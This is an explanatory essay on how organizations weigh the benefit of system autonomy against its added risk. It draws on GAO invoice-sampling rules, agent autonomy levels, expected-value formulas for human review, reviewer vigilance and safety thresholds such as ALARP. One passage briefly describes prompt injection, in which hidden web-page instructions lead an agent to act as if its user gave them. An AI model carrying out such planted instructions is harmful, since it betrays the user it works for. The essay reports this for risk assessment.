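# How organizations decide that the benefit of autonomy justifies the added risk

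## What an organization decides when it lets a system act alone

Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without a person approving or performing each step. Companies, hospitals, armed forces and space agencies grant it because a system that doesn't have to wait for a person can act sooner, in more places or for less money. In exchange, they accept some added risk of failure. The system may be a spacecraft, a diagnostic device or an AI agent, which is an AI system that plans and uses tools over many steps to reach a goal. The stakes differ greatly, but the decision has the same parts in every case, and even an office that pays bills has to deal with each of them.

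### Paying an invoice without a signature

Suppose an office wants its payment software to pay small invoices without anyone checking them first. US government agencies have faced a similar choice since the 1960s, under rules from the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, now called the Government Accountability Office. GAO's *Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000) describes the older routine, in which staff compared the order, the receiving report and the bill for every invoice. A certifying officer then authorized payment and could be personally liable for a wrong one. If software does the comparing and the officer still signs, the office has supervised operation, in which the system proposes or acts while a person reviews and can stop or correct it.

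Under sampling, staff examine a random selection of the invoices below a ceiling, which was $2,500 when GAO wrote the guide, and the agency pays the rest unexamined. To judge whether that is a good idea, the agency needs to compare the benefit and the added risk with a baseline, which is what would happen without the autonomy. GAO's baseline is examining every invoice. Compared with that, sampling makes it more likely that the agency overpays without noticing. GAO treats the savings as real only if the cost of examining the sample, plus the projected losses from errors in the unexamined invoices, is less than the cost of examining every invoice.

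GAO concedes in the same guide that it is virtually impossible for certifying officers to review every invoice themselves, given the volume of transactions and the pressure to pay promptly. The fair baseline for an autonomous system is therefore the checking that busy staff actually do, which presumably misses some errors too.

Safeguards reduce the risk further. The ceiling limits the loss on any one invoice, the sample exposes recurring faults, and the agency can ask suppliers to return overpayments. Residual risk is the risk that remains with these safeguards in place. Here, it consists of overpayments that the sample misses and the agency never recovers.

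Someone must then accept the remaining risk. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision by a named authority to proceed despite a stated residual risk, and the acceptance authority is the person or body entitled to make it. US law specifies that authority for invoices. Under the U.S. Code's section *Audits by agencies*, the head of an agency may prescribe sampling after deciding that it will save money, and the Comptroller General, who runs GAO, may cap the size of the vouchers covered. An officer who relies on the procedure in good faith is not liable for a payment that went unexamined because of it, provided the officer and the agency head diligently try to recover the money. In *Payment Processing*, a 2005 letter about electronic billing, GAO still required certifying officers to know an automated system well enough to judge whether they can rely on it.

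An acceptance authority can also refuse. The Defense Finance and Accounting Service, which pays the US military's bills, once asked to sample certain contract payments of up to $500,000, two hundred times the ceiling, and projected savings of about $4.2 million a year. GAO rejected the request in *Statistical Sampling Plan for Voucher Prepayment Examination* because the submission did not justify the projected savings or make clear how the plan would protect the government's interest. Officers who went ahead would have risked personal liability.

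### Which functions, and what is left for the person

Few organizations hand over a whole job at once. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that automation can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each function can be manual, fully automatic or anywhere in between, and one system can combine different levels. To process an invoice, for example, software might read the invoice and the two documents it is checked against, compare their quantities and prices, choose whether to pay or hold, and send the money. An office can automate every step except the choice, which it leaves to a person.

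That arrangement may be less safe than it looks. If the software misread the receiving report, the comparison it compiles for the person will still look correct. Because automation changes what people do instead of simply replacing them, Parasuraman and colleagues would judge a design primarily by how well people perform when working with it, and secondarily by the automation's reliability and the consequences of its wrong decisions.

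In a 2020 critique carried by STS Roundtable, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman accepted that the four functions refine the older single scale, which runs from manual to automatic, but objected that the underlying message was still that full automation is the goal. His objection matters to anyone using such a scale to make a decision, because a higher level is worth having only if it brings a benefit that a lower one does not.

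*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its scale on what remains for the user to do. Its example varies only the user's role. The agent has the same model, tools and computer at every level, and the same request, which is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
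|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests search queries, summarizes reports and completes code when asked | Plans and runs the whole inquiry |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and works on its share of the tasks | Edits the plan, keeps some tasks and can take over the agent's work at any time |
| Consultant | Plans and carries out the research, asking for direction along the way | Comments, requests changes and can pause the agent, but may be unable to take over |
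| Approver | Carries out its own plan and stops only for blockers or consequential actions | Supplies passwords and confirms or rejects what the agent puts forward |
| Observer | Does everything and works around obstacles | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

The approver's role is the one most likely to mislead. A company that gives its staff this role can truthfully report that a person approves the important actions, even though every other step goes unreviewed. Feng and colleagues point out that disengaged users may approve actions carelessly, and that the agent must itself recognize which actions are important enough to ask about.

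An organization can use several of these roles at once. In the payment office, a person might be an observer for invoices under $2,500 and an approver for those above it. The $2,500 threshold is then one of the system's operating limits, which are the tasks, places, sums or conditions within which it may act alone.

Products on the market also mix the roles. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five roles to 30 widely used agents, using public information up to the end of 2025. A chat product could sit at the bottom of the scale in ordinary conversation and near the top in its research mode. Command-line coding agents asked for confirmation before editing files or running commands, whereas several browser agents stopped only for high-risk steps such as logins and payments. On platforms where businesses build their own agents, a person typically designs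 the agent step by step, and then an incoming email or a database change can start it with nobody involved. One such platform, HubSpot's Breeze, requires approval by default, but automatically triggered agents can run without it. An employee who sets up an agent to run without approval has accepted a risk on the company's behalf, whether or not anyone with the authority to accept that risk knows about it.

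### What a system can do and what it may do

Feng and colleagues describe autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. An organization can require a highly capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a much weaker one run alone on a simple, well-bounded task. They also separate autonomy from agency, which depends in practice on the tools an agent has. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unattended has high autonomy and little agency. An organization can therefore adjust an agent's tools as well as its autonomy, and removing a tool will sometimes reduce the risk with less effort than adding an approval.

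Permission depends on the setting as well as on the machine. *ARC* (2026), a proposed governance scheme for autonomous robots, gives the example of a robot that works alone in a warehouse but does not automatically have permission to work alone in a care home, though its abilities are the same. Human organizations have always distinguished ability from permission. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes the fully capable employee who must still ask before acting.

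Capability scores are also a poor guide to permission because they can reflect a success rate too low for unsupervised work. The evaluation group METR reports the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. An accounts department would not let software pay invoices if it succeeded only half the time. METR does not publish a figure for 99% success. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring it accurately would take many more tasks, which would have to be very short, and that the result would be much more sensitive to a few broken tasks.

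Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how much permission users give Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that many had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted runs nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models cannot be the whole explanation.

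Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. That may well be right, though the company sells the agent. One would also expect such a gap if users were waiting for evidence before granting more autonomy.

### The benefits and the added risks

The clearest benefit of autonomy is that a system can act where no person can. *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Amini, Azari and colleagues, 2020) was written largely by NASA engineers to argue for more autonomy in spacecraft. Its rule is that autonomy becomes necessary when events move faster than a message can travel to the controllers and back. The Deep Impact mission had to hit a comet about 7 kilometres across at 10 kilometres per second. Nobody on Earth could determine the comet's exact size, shape and orbit beforehand, so the impactor had to steer itself. Controllers could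 not have supervised it, so the alternative to autonomy was a mission that would probably miss.

More often, a person could do the work, but later. The Dawn spacecraft relied on continuous low thrust, so losing four days of thrust delayed its first planned orbit of the dwarf planet Ceres by 26 days. Amini and colleagues argue that software able to restore a spacecraft to working order without waiting for ground controllers would reduce such delays. Autonomy can also improve access. For example, an autonomous diagnostic device can serve a clinic that has no specialist to read its images.

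Cost savings are the easiest benefit to quantify, but also the easiest to assume. Amini and colleagues note that NASA's science directorate spent $2.4 billion on mission operations over ten years, so running those missions 20% more efficiently would have freed $480 million. However, the 20% is an assumed figure that nobody had measured.

Autonomy may also reduce errors. On the Curiosity rover, software that picks targets for a laser instrument hit the preferred kind of rock over 93% of the time, compared with 24% for blind targeting. This comparison does not show that the software chooses better than a geologist with time to look at the pictures. Feng and colleagues accept that a user's intervention can make the result worse, for instance when the information is too complex for the user to follow, but they would expect a developer to demonstrate this.

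Some of the added risks are failures that the supervised process did not have. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* acknowledges that an agent with less oversight has more room to misread what its user wants. Agents that read web pages are also open to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a page and the agent carries them out as if they came from its user. Staufer and colleagues found documented vulnerabilities to such attacks in two of the five browser agents they studied.

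Autonomy also removes chances to correct a mistake. Feng and colleagues warn that small errors can compound over many steps when nobody intervenes, and some actions cannot be undone. Anthropic used its own model to classify nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) and estimated that 73% had a human in the loop in some way and only 0.8% were irreversible. That would still be about 8,000 irreversible actions, and the percentage doesn't show how much harm the worst of them could do. The ability to stop an agent also matters, and Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the 30 agents in their index.

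Finally, copies of the same system can fail in the same way. A careless clerk's mistakes affect only the invoices that clerk handles, while a fault in payment software recurs on every invoice of the same kind in every office that runs it. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so an outage or a safety regression in one family could affect many companies' products at once. Such failures are easier to find in a random sample than scattered human mistakes, but the system may have repeated them many times by then.

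### The order of the decision

In 1997 the US Department of Energy asked to pay invoices under $25,000 from established suppliers on the assumption that the goods had arrived, unless someone reported otherwise. GAO's reply, *Payment Processing* (1997), contains most of the steps needed to make a decision about autonomy.

An organization first identifies its options. The department could keep confirming each delivery, stop confirming, or stop confirming and also examine only a sample of the invoices. A proposal that offers only full checking or none leaves out such intermediate choices. The organization then identifies the benefit, because without one it has no reason to accept any added risk. Next, it assesses the risk. The department risked overpaying, but this risk was reduced by reasonable assurance that it could get its money back and by its continuing satisfactory relationship with the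 supplier. GAO required an assessment showing that the benefits of sampling, set against the additional risks, exceeded the projected costs.

An organization has to set the acceptable error rate before anyone approves the plan. Otherwise it can call whatever rate it gets tolerable. GAO required that errors stay within established thresholds. GAO found that the proposal addressed its conditions, and it also suggested one further control.

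Monitoring continues after approval and can lead the organization to reconsider it. The department was to estimate its error rate periodically from a random sample of all invoices paid under the new procedure. GAO also suggested that the department's annual review of its controls emphasize testing the new controls at the end of the first year, and that the extra testing continue through the following year if the change took effect late.

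## Comparing autonomous and supervised operation by expected value

GAO's test of whether sampling invoices saves money is an expected-value comparison. An option's expected value is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An organization can make the same comparison for any task that a person could review, if it can roughly estimate how often the system errs, how often a reviewer catches an error, what an uncaught error costs and what the review costs.

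### The break-even failure rate

Suppose a system gets a share p of its tasks wrong and each uncaught error costs L. If the system acts alone, the expected loss is p × L per task. Now suppose a person reviews every task at a cost of r, which includes the cost of delay, and detects a share c of the errors in time. This share is the catch rate. The expected loss under supervised operation is r + p × (1 − c) × L. Review therefore saves p × c × L and costs r, so it is worth keeping while

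p × c × L > r.

The two arrangements have equal expected value when the failure rate p equals r / (c × L). If the system fails less often than this break-even rate, the organization does better on average by letting it act alone.

In a hypothetical office, payment software gets 1% of invoices wrong. A clerk's review costs $4 per invoice, half in wages and half in delay, and catches 60% of the errors. If an uncaught error costs $500, review saves an average of 0.01 × 0.6 × $500 = $3 per invoice, so the office loses $1 on each invoice it reviews. Review would break even if the software got 1.33% of invoices wrong. If an uncaught error costs $5,000, with everything else unchanged, review saves $30 per invoice and the break-even error rate drops to 0.13%.

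*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the same condition, in different notation, for software that reads financial documents. The condition implies that a single confidence threshold for the whole document is generally a poor rule, because a wrong account number does more harm than a misspelled street name. L should also include losses to outsiders, which a company may be tempted to leave out.

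Delay is the part of r that organizations most easily overlook. A reviewer who spends longer on one draft keeps the others waiting, and *Queue & AI* (2026) values the reviewer's time by the waiting it adds across the queue. The same review therefore adds more total delay as the queue grows, and may stop being justified even if the risk of error is unchanged.

An error counts as caught only if someone corrects it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments under SNAP, the US food assistance program, in which AI flags possible errors and staff correct them. In the main case, AI flagged 80% of the errors it could detect and staff corrected 80% of those, which gives a catch rate of 64% for detectable errors. When staff corrected only 60% of the flagged errors, reviewing just the flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the target, compared with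 21 when staff corrected them all. Failed corrections still took staff time, so a lower c did not lower r.

Organizations can usually choose partial review instead of full review or none. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested AI reviewers on AI drafts, with a stated loss of 3 minutes for each lookup and 10 hours for each error that escaped. Nine lookups caught every planted defect and took 27 minutes, so checking everything was worthwhile only if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts were defective. A single lookup caught 32% of defects, so it broke even at a defect rate of about 1.6%. With 5% of drafts defective, one lookup saved an average of about four minutes per draft compared with checking everything, and more compared with checking nothing. Yet the AI reviewers almost always checked nothing or everything, and they switched between the two near the break-even point implied by the stated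 losses.

It also matters whether an organization can tell which tasks need review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its tasks and the other 29.6%. The most likely explanation is that the second system's errors were easier to predict.

### When the reviewer is wrong

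So far the reviewer has missed errors but never made any. Real reviewers also stop actions that were right. If a reviewer wrongly stops a share w of the correct actions, at a cost of S each, and turns a further share e of them into errors that nobody catches, review is worth keeping only while

p × c × L > r + (1 − p) × (w × S + e × L).

In the $5,000 example, suppose the clerk wrongly holds 2% of good invoices, at $100 each, and introduces payment errors into another 0.2%. The holds cost an average of about $2 per invoice and the errors about $10, so the net gain from review falls from $26 to about $14. If the clerk introduces errors into 0.6% of good invoices, those errors cost almost as much as the ones review removes, and the office also pays for the clerk's time. Such a small error rate has this large an effect because good invoices outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc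 Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) considers accuracy alone and proves a similar result, that sending a set of cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate on those cases than the model.

Reviewers do fail this test. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians, over a third of them final-year students, classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The system was right 90% of the time, but the physicians' final answers were right about 81% of the time, so their involvement nearly doubled the errors.

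The researchers then degraded the system in steps until all its advice was wrong. Physicians still answered correctly 58% of the time, far better than if they had followed the system blindly, but the group that first classified each sound unaided did better before seeing the advice than after. Only 12.5% of participants said, unprompted, that they had noticed the decline. This was a laboratory task with no patients, and the system deteriorated much faster than is usual in practice. Even so, the same reviewers made a good system's results worse and a broken system's results better, so an organization needs to measure its reviewers' performance at its own system's error rate.

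### Person or machine

Some tasks can be given to either a person or a machine, with neither checking the other. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, gave an expected-value criterion for choosing between them when the task is detecting failures. The criterion requires the prior probability of a failure, the probabilities that the person and the machine will each miss a failure or raise a false alarm, and the gains from right decisions and losses from wrong ones. Only the probabilities of a miss or a false alarm depend on who does the detecting.

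Let f be the probability of a failure, M the amount by which a miss is worse than a correct detection, and F the amount by which a false alarm is worse than correctly raising none. A detector's expected loss is then f × (its miss rate) × M + (1 − f) × (its false-alarm rate) × F. Subtracting one detector's loss from the other's shows that the person is the better choice when

f × (machine's miss rate − person's miss rate) × M > (1 − f) × (person's false-alarm rate − machine's false-alarm rate) × F.

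Suppose the machine misses 1% of failures and raises false alarms in 2% of normal cases, while the person misses 10% and raises false alarms in 0.5%. If one case in 1,000 is a failure, the person is the better choice unless a miss is more than about 166 times as harmful as a false alarm. If one case in 100 is a failure, the machine is the better choice once a miss is more than about 16 times as harmful. The machine detects more failures than the person at both rates, so that fact alone doesn't determine which is the better choice.

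*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses the same kinds of payoff for a person working with an automated target classifier. In that model, a person who must approve an engagement faces the same decision as one who may only veto it, except that the first must act for the engagement to proceed. This difference matters when the reviewer is distracted, because an approval system waits for a response while a veto system goes ahead without one. Under a veto, the catch rate therefore drops to zero whenever the reviewer isn't paying attention.

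In *Control Authority Network Analysis Applied to Lunar Outpost Deployment*, Alemany, Morse and Easter (2007), of Georgia Tech and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, extended this reasoning to a whole mission. They asked who should make each decision while one crew lived on the Moon, a second travelled there and an uncrewed rover explored. They drew a tree of possible events for each phase. Hardware failures had fixed probabilities, while the probability of a correct decision depended on who made it and how much time they had. They calculated the probability of an outcome, such as losing the crew, by multiplying the probabilities along each path that led to it and adding the results.

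They compared four arrangements:

- Ground controllers decide, using a computer's analysis.
- The flight crew decides, using the onboard computer's analysis.
- The crew reports what it sees and the ground decides, without computers.
- The onboard computer proposes and the crew confirms.

Choosing the best arrangement for each decision gave a lower risk than using any single arrangement throughout. The numbers were placeholder estimates in arbitrary units of time, and the text is inconsistent about which single arrangement was best in transit, so the study is better evidence for the method than for any particular allocation.

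It also shows that a reviewer's performance varies with workload and practice. When three decisions reached the ground controllers at once, they gave the most urgent one the attention it needed, and the other two became less likely to go right. Reassigning those two to other decision-makers raised the overall chance of success. Crew members who had not driven the rover for months became worse at it, while those who did a task daily declined much less. Alemany and colleagues therefore suggest that keeping the crew involved may be worthwhile even when a computer looks like the best choice, so that the crew can take over later. The per-task formula leaves out this benefit of review.

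### Why people miss rare errors

A more reliable system gives its reviewers fewer errors to find, and people who rarely find anything tend to miss more of what is there. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that older vigilance experiments suggest people find rare items less often, but that those experiments used brief signals, while a radiologist's image stays in view until the radiologist moves on. The extra time does not solve the problem. In one simulated baggage-screening task, described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

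Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one and became much more inclined to answer "absent", but there was no reliable change in their ability to tell a target from a distractor. The pattern was not reliably different for professionals and novices. The shift was larger when people received immediate feedback on each answer, perhaps because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so the average may be inflated, and few studies tested target rates below 1%, where a good automated system might operate.

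Inattention also contributes to missed errors. From an experiment with 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). Trust in the machine is another problem. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, a mock model drew boxes around supposed targets, and people became more likely to accept a box with no target in it as the model's accuracy rose. Reviewers also cannot be relied on to know how much they miss. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for diagnostic evidence.

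Most of this evidence comes from visual search, so it is better evidence of the effect's direction in other kinds of review than of its size. But even a moderate fall in c can reverse a decision. Suppose the office's software improves, so that p falls from 1% to 0.2%, with L still at $5,000. At the old catch rate of 60%, review saves $6 and costs $4. If the clerk now catches only 30% of errors, review saves only $3 and is no longer worth doing. An office that still relied on a catch rate measured when errors were common would keep paying for a review that costs more than it saves.

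The organization could drop the review or repair it. Restoring the catch rate to 60% would save another $3 an invoice, so a repaired review is worth keeping if the repair costs less than $2. The most promising repair is to plant known errors among the invoices. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. The students detected more of the real targets when 50 extra displays, each with a known T and followed by feedback, were mixed in with 250 real ones. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the planted targets were of that kind. Planted invoices with wrong totals would therefore probably do little to help a clerk notice a fraudulent bank account.

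Becker and colleagues list simpler remedies that had been tried without removing the effect, including forced delays, video recording the searcher, and live feedback on which areas the searcher had not yet looked at. The evidence on using two searchers is mixed.

Planted errors also measure c directly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends tracking how many planted errors a reviewer finds over time, and comparing how often the reviewer overrides the machine with how often the machine is known to err. A reviewer who never overrides a machine that makes mistakes is not really reviewing it. Similarly, a high approval rate for an AI agent's requests may mean either that the requests are good or that nobody is reading them.

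### What a reversible trial is worth

The calculations so far assume that the office knows p. Suppose instead that the office thinks new software is equally likely to have an error rate of 0.05% or 0.5%. Review still costs $4 and catches 60% of errors, and an uncaught error costs $5,000. At the lower rate, dropping review gains $2.50 an invoice. At the higher rate, it loses $11. On average it loses $4.25, so an office that couldn't change its decision later would keep its reviewers.

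The answer changes if the office runs a trial first. It could let the software pay 2,000 invoices without review, audit all of them afterwards at $10 each, and then decide how to handle the other 98,000 invoices it expects. The figures below compare each choice with keeping review throughout, assuming for now that the trial reveals the true error rate.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
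| Keep review | Baseline | $0 |
| Drop review permanently | 100,000 × −$4.25 | −$425,000 |
| Run the trial, then decide | −$8,500 in trial losses − $20,000 for the audit + ½ × 98,000 × $2.50 | $94,000 |

The trial is valuable because the office can restore review if the results are bad. If it couldn't, the trial would just be the first 2,000 invoices of a permanent change. If the office dismissed its clerks at the start, or let them get out of practice as the lunar crew did, it would lose some or all of the $94,000. It should therefore be willing to pay to keep them available.

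Trials can mislead. In 2,000 invoices, the better software would make one error on average and the worse software would make ten. If the office goes ahead whenever it finds four errors or fewer, it has about a 3% chance of keeping the worse software and a 0.4% chance of rejecting the better one. The chance of these mistakes reduces the value of the trial to about $78,000. The office might also learn the error rate without granting any autonomy, by auditing the software's proposals while clerks continue to review them. That would avoid the $8,500 in trial losses, but it would not reveal problems that arise only when the software runs without review.

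### Ruin, shared errors and unknown probabilities

An office that handles 100,000 invoices can rely on averages because no single error matters much. But a company worth $10 million might gain $2,000 from each autonomous task while running a one-in-10,000 risk of destroying itself each time. The expected loss is $1,000 a task, so the task looks worthwhile, yet after 10,000 tasks the chance that the company still exists is about 37%. A defender of expected value can answer that the loss L was set too low, since ruin also forfeits the company's future earnings. That correction is fair for money, but it is harder to apply when the loss is people's lives or anything else that no sum could compensate for.

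Errors shared by many copies of a system create the same problem on a smaller scale. If 100 copies each do one task with a 1% error rate, the expected number of errors is one, whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, the chance of ten or more at once is less than one in a million, but if all the copies share one fault, there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail together. Multiplying p by L misses this difference unless L reflects the damage 100 simultaneous failures would do.

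Shared errors also weaken review by other AI systems. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) models agents that sometimes all err or all succeed together, and otherwise err independently, with a correlation of ρ between any two agents' errors. If each agent errs with probability q, the chance that one agent catches another's error is (1 − ρ) × (1 − q). With a 10% error rate, an independent reviewer would catch 90% of errors. At a correlation of 0.5, the reviewer would catch 45%, and a perfectly correlated reviewer would catch none, even though it is also 90% accurate.

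Sometimes nobody knows p, the probability that a task causes the loss. People tend to treat probabilities of one in 100,000 and one in 100 million as much the same, according to *Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*. For a loss of $100 million and a catch rate of 60%, review saves an expected $600 per task at the first probability and 60 cents at the second. A $4 review is therefore worth its price only at the first, but most people can't tell the two probabilities apart by intuition. A large enough trial may bound p statistically for ordinary errors, but no affordable number of trials will do so for events this rare.

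Supporters of expected value can reply that an organization that refuses to estimate p still acts on an assumption about it. If a $4 review catches 60% of errors and each uncaught error loses $5,000, an office that keeps the review is acting as if p were above 0.13%, whether or not anyone has written that down. A rule of avoiding the worst case also does not automatically favor human control, since Deep Impact would probably have missed its comet if it had waited for instructions.

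The argument for caution is that when the plausible values of p span several orders of magnitude, the result mostly depends on which one someone chose, and that person may want the project approved. Waiting also preserves the chance to learn, which an irreversible loss would end. An expected-value calculation can account for much of this, because uncertainty about p makes a reversible trial more valuable. The remaining disagreement is about cases where no safe trial is possible, and in those cases a precise-looking average deserves little weight.

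In *A Risk-Constrained Multi-Stage Decision Making Approach to the Architectural Analysis*, Kuwata, Pavone and Balaram planned the landing of a proposed Mars rover to minimize its drive to a scientific target. They considered only plans that kept the probability of mission failure below a fixed limit, however much driving a riskier plan would save. They had usable probabilities for disturbances during entry, mainly wind, so they averaged over those disturbances. They had none for the errors of two new landing technologies, so they assumed the worst case within stated bounds.

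This seems the better model for high-stakes autonomy, but it depends on knowing those bounds. Engineers can state how far a lander might drift, but an AI agent with broad access to tools may have no comparable bound unless someone restricts its tools first. In Kuwata and colleagues' method, the user must also set the limit on failure, and the problem has no solution if no plan satisfies that limit.

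## Setting the level of acceptable risk

An expected-value comparison can favor autonomy even when the people exposed to its failures would be in serious danger. Organizations therefore also need a rule, fixed in advance, for how much residual risk they will accept. Some set an absolute limit, some compare the system with the people it would replace, and some rate each hazard on a grid.

### A ceiling, with cost-benefit reasoning below it

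The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplace safety in Great Britain. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) puts the limit of tolerable risk at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have no choice about the risk. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, an organization may carry on only if it has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

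The Court of Appeal settled the meaning of "reasonably practicable" in a mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). It held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner escapes liability only by showing that this sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and that the risk is insignificant in comparison. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* still uses this definition. The trade magazine SHP points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and that it predates the 1974 act that HSE enforces.

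HSE (2025) always requires the disproportion between cost and benefit to be gross, but does not define "gross". At the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, HSE suggested that an employer might refuse a measure to protect workers only if it cost more than three times its benefit. For measures to protect the public, it suggested a factor between two and ten, depending on the level of risk.

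Suppose a port runs driverless trucks in a yard where 20 people work, and each worker has a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of being killed by one. Better sensors would cut that yearly risk to 1 in 100,000 for ten years.

- The sensors would prevent 20 × 10 × (0.00005 − 0.00001) = 0.008 deaths on average. At £2 million per death prevented, the benefit is £16,000.
- The sensors cost £60,000 but would also prevent £20,000 of damage to the trucks. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* offsets such savings against the cost, so the net cost is £40,000.
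- With a factor of three, the port must buy the sensors unless they cost more than £48,000 net.

The port therefore has to buy sensors that would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. If each worker's risk were 1 in 500, the port would have to reduce the risk or stop the trucks, however much money they made.

The same factor applies to human review. If an organization must keep a reviewer until the cost exceeds k times the benefit, it keeps the review while k × p × c × L > r, and the break-even failure rate falls to r / (k × c × L). When k is three, a system may act alone only if its failure rate is less than a third of the break-even rate without the factor.

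A ceiling's strictness also depends on which risks it covers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how US regulators of rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same. A company that applies its full ceiling to each of ten AI agents, instead of dividing it among them, could accept ten times the risk it intended.

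Some regulators also lower the permitted probability of an accident faster than the number of deaths rises. The Dutch nuclear limit is 1 in 100,000 per year for an accident that kills 10 people, but 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100. This is one way to account for ruinous losses that don't show up in an average. Such limits vary widely between countries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the level that British authorities accept for 1,000 deaths from transporting dangerous substances is 100,000 times the level that Swiss authorities accept for fixed installations and tunnels.

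### Comparison with people

A ceiling on risk requires an estimate of absolute risk, and it does not show whether the system is safer than what it replaces. Regulators of automated driving have therefore compared it with human driving. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry concluded that licensing automated driving is justifiable only if it promises less harm than human driving, a principle known as positive risk balance. The commission accepted that some residual risk is unavoidable and did not consider this a reason to keep the technology off the road if the balance is positive.

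The answer depends on which human drivers the regulator uses for comparison. Suppose an automated fleet drives 50 million miles a year and has 80 injury crashes per 100 million miles, or 40 a year. The human rates below are invented for illustration.

| Who would otherwise drive | Crashes per 100 million miles | Crashes in 50 million miles | Effect of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drivers | 100 | 50 | 10 fewer |
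| Careful and competent drivers | 60 | 30 | 10 more |
| Tired workers going home from night shifts | 150 | 75 | 35 fewer |
| Experienced taxi drivers | 40 | 20 | 20 more |
| Nobody, because the trip would not happen | 0 | 0 | 40 more |

The last three rows describe the humans actually available, and only those rows show how many crashes the fleet adds or prevents. Likewise, comparing a diagnostic device with an expert the patients will never see understates the device's value to them.

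The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses two of these comparators. Its safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads than Great Britain would otherwise have. If the fleet in the table replaced average drivers, it would make the roads safer but would still be less safe than careful and competent drivers. A fleet with 50 crashes per 100 million miles would meet the careful-driver standard, but it would make the roads more dangerous if it mainly replaced the taxi drivers.

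There is a case for comparing an automated system with both the human available to do the task and a careful human. The available human is the right comparator for counting casualties. But a pedestrian hit by an automated car can reasonably object that a careful driver would have stopped, even if the car replaced a drunk driver.

The Department for Transport's June consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes ten draft principles and sets the standard at that of a careful and competent driver. The department considers this higher than the standard of the average driver, since the average includes people who are distracted, tired or intoxicated. It rejected anything higher because nobody has defined such a standard, and because a stricter rule than the planned international one would probably delay deployment and its safety benefits. When an earlier government proposed the same standard,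 56% of respondents were in favor and 39% were against. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that vehicles could meet this one.

The department also declined to set a numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions compared with human drivers. Early deployments will be too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, and collision statistics are available only after the vehicle is on the road. The draft principles instead describe behavior, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic law and adapting to the weather. The department assumes that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers, but a vehicle could drive without error in every test and still have a rare software fault. The government will have to check this assumption through the annual monitoring that the Act requires.

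The department cites encouraging research from the United States by the robotaxi company Waymo, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver. The department takes this to suggest that the cars do better than the average human driver. The research does not establish how they compare with careful drivers, or how another company's cars would do in Britain.

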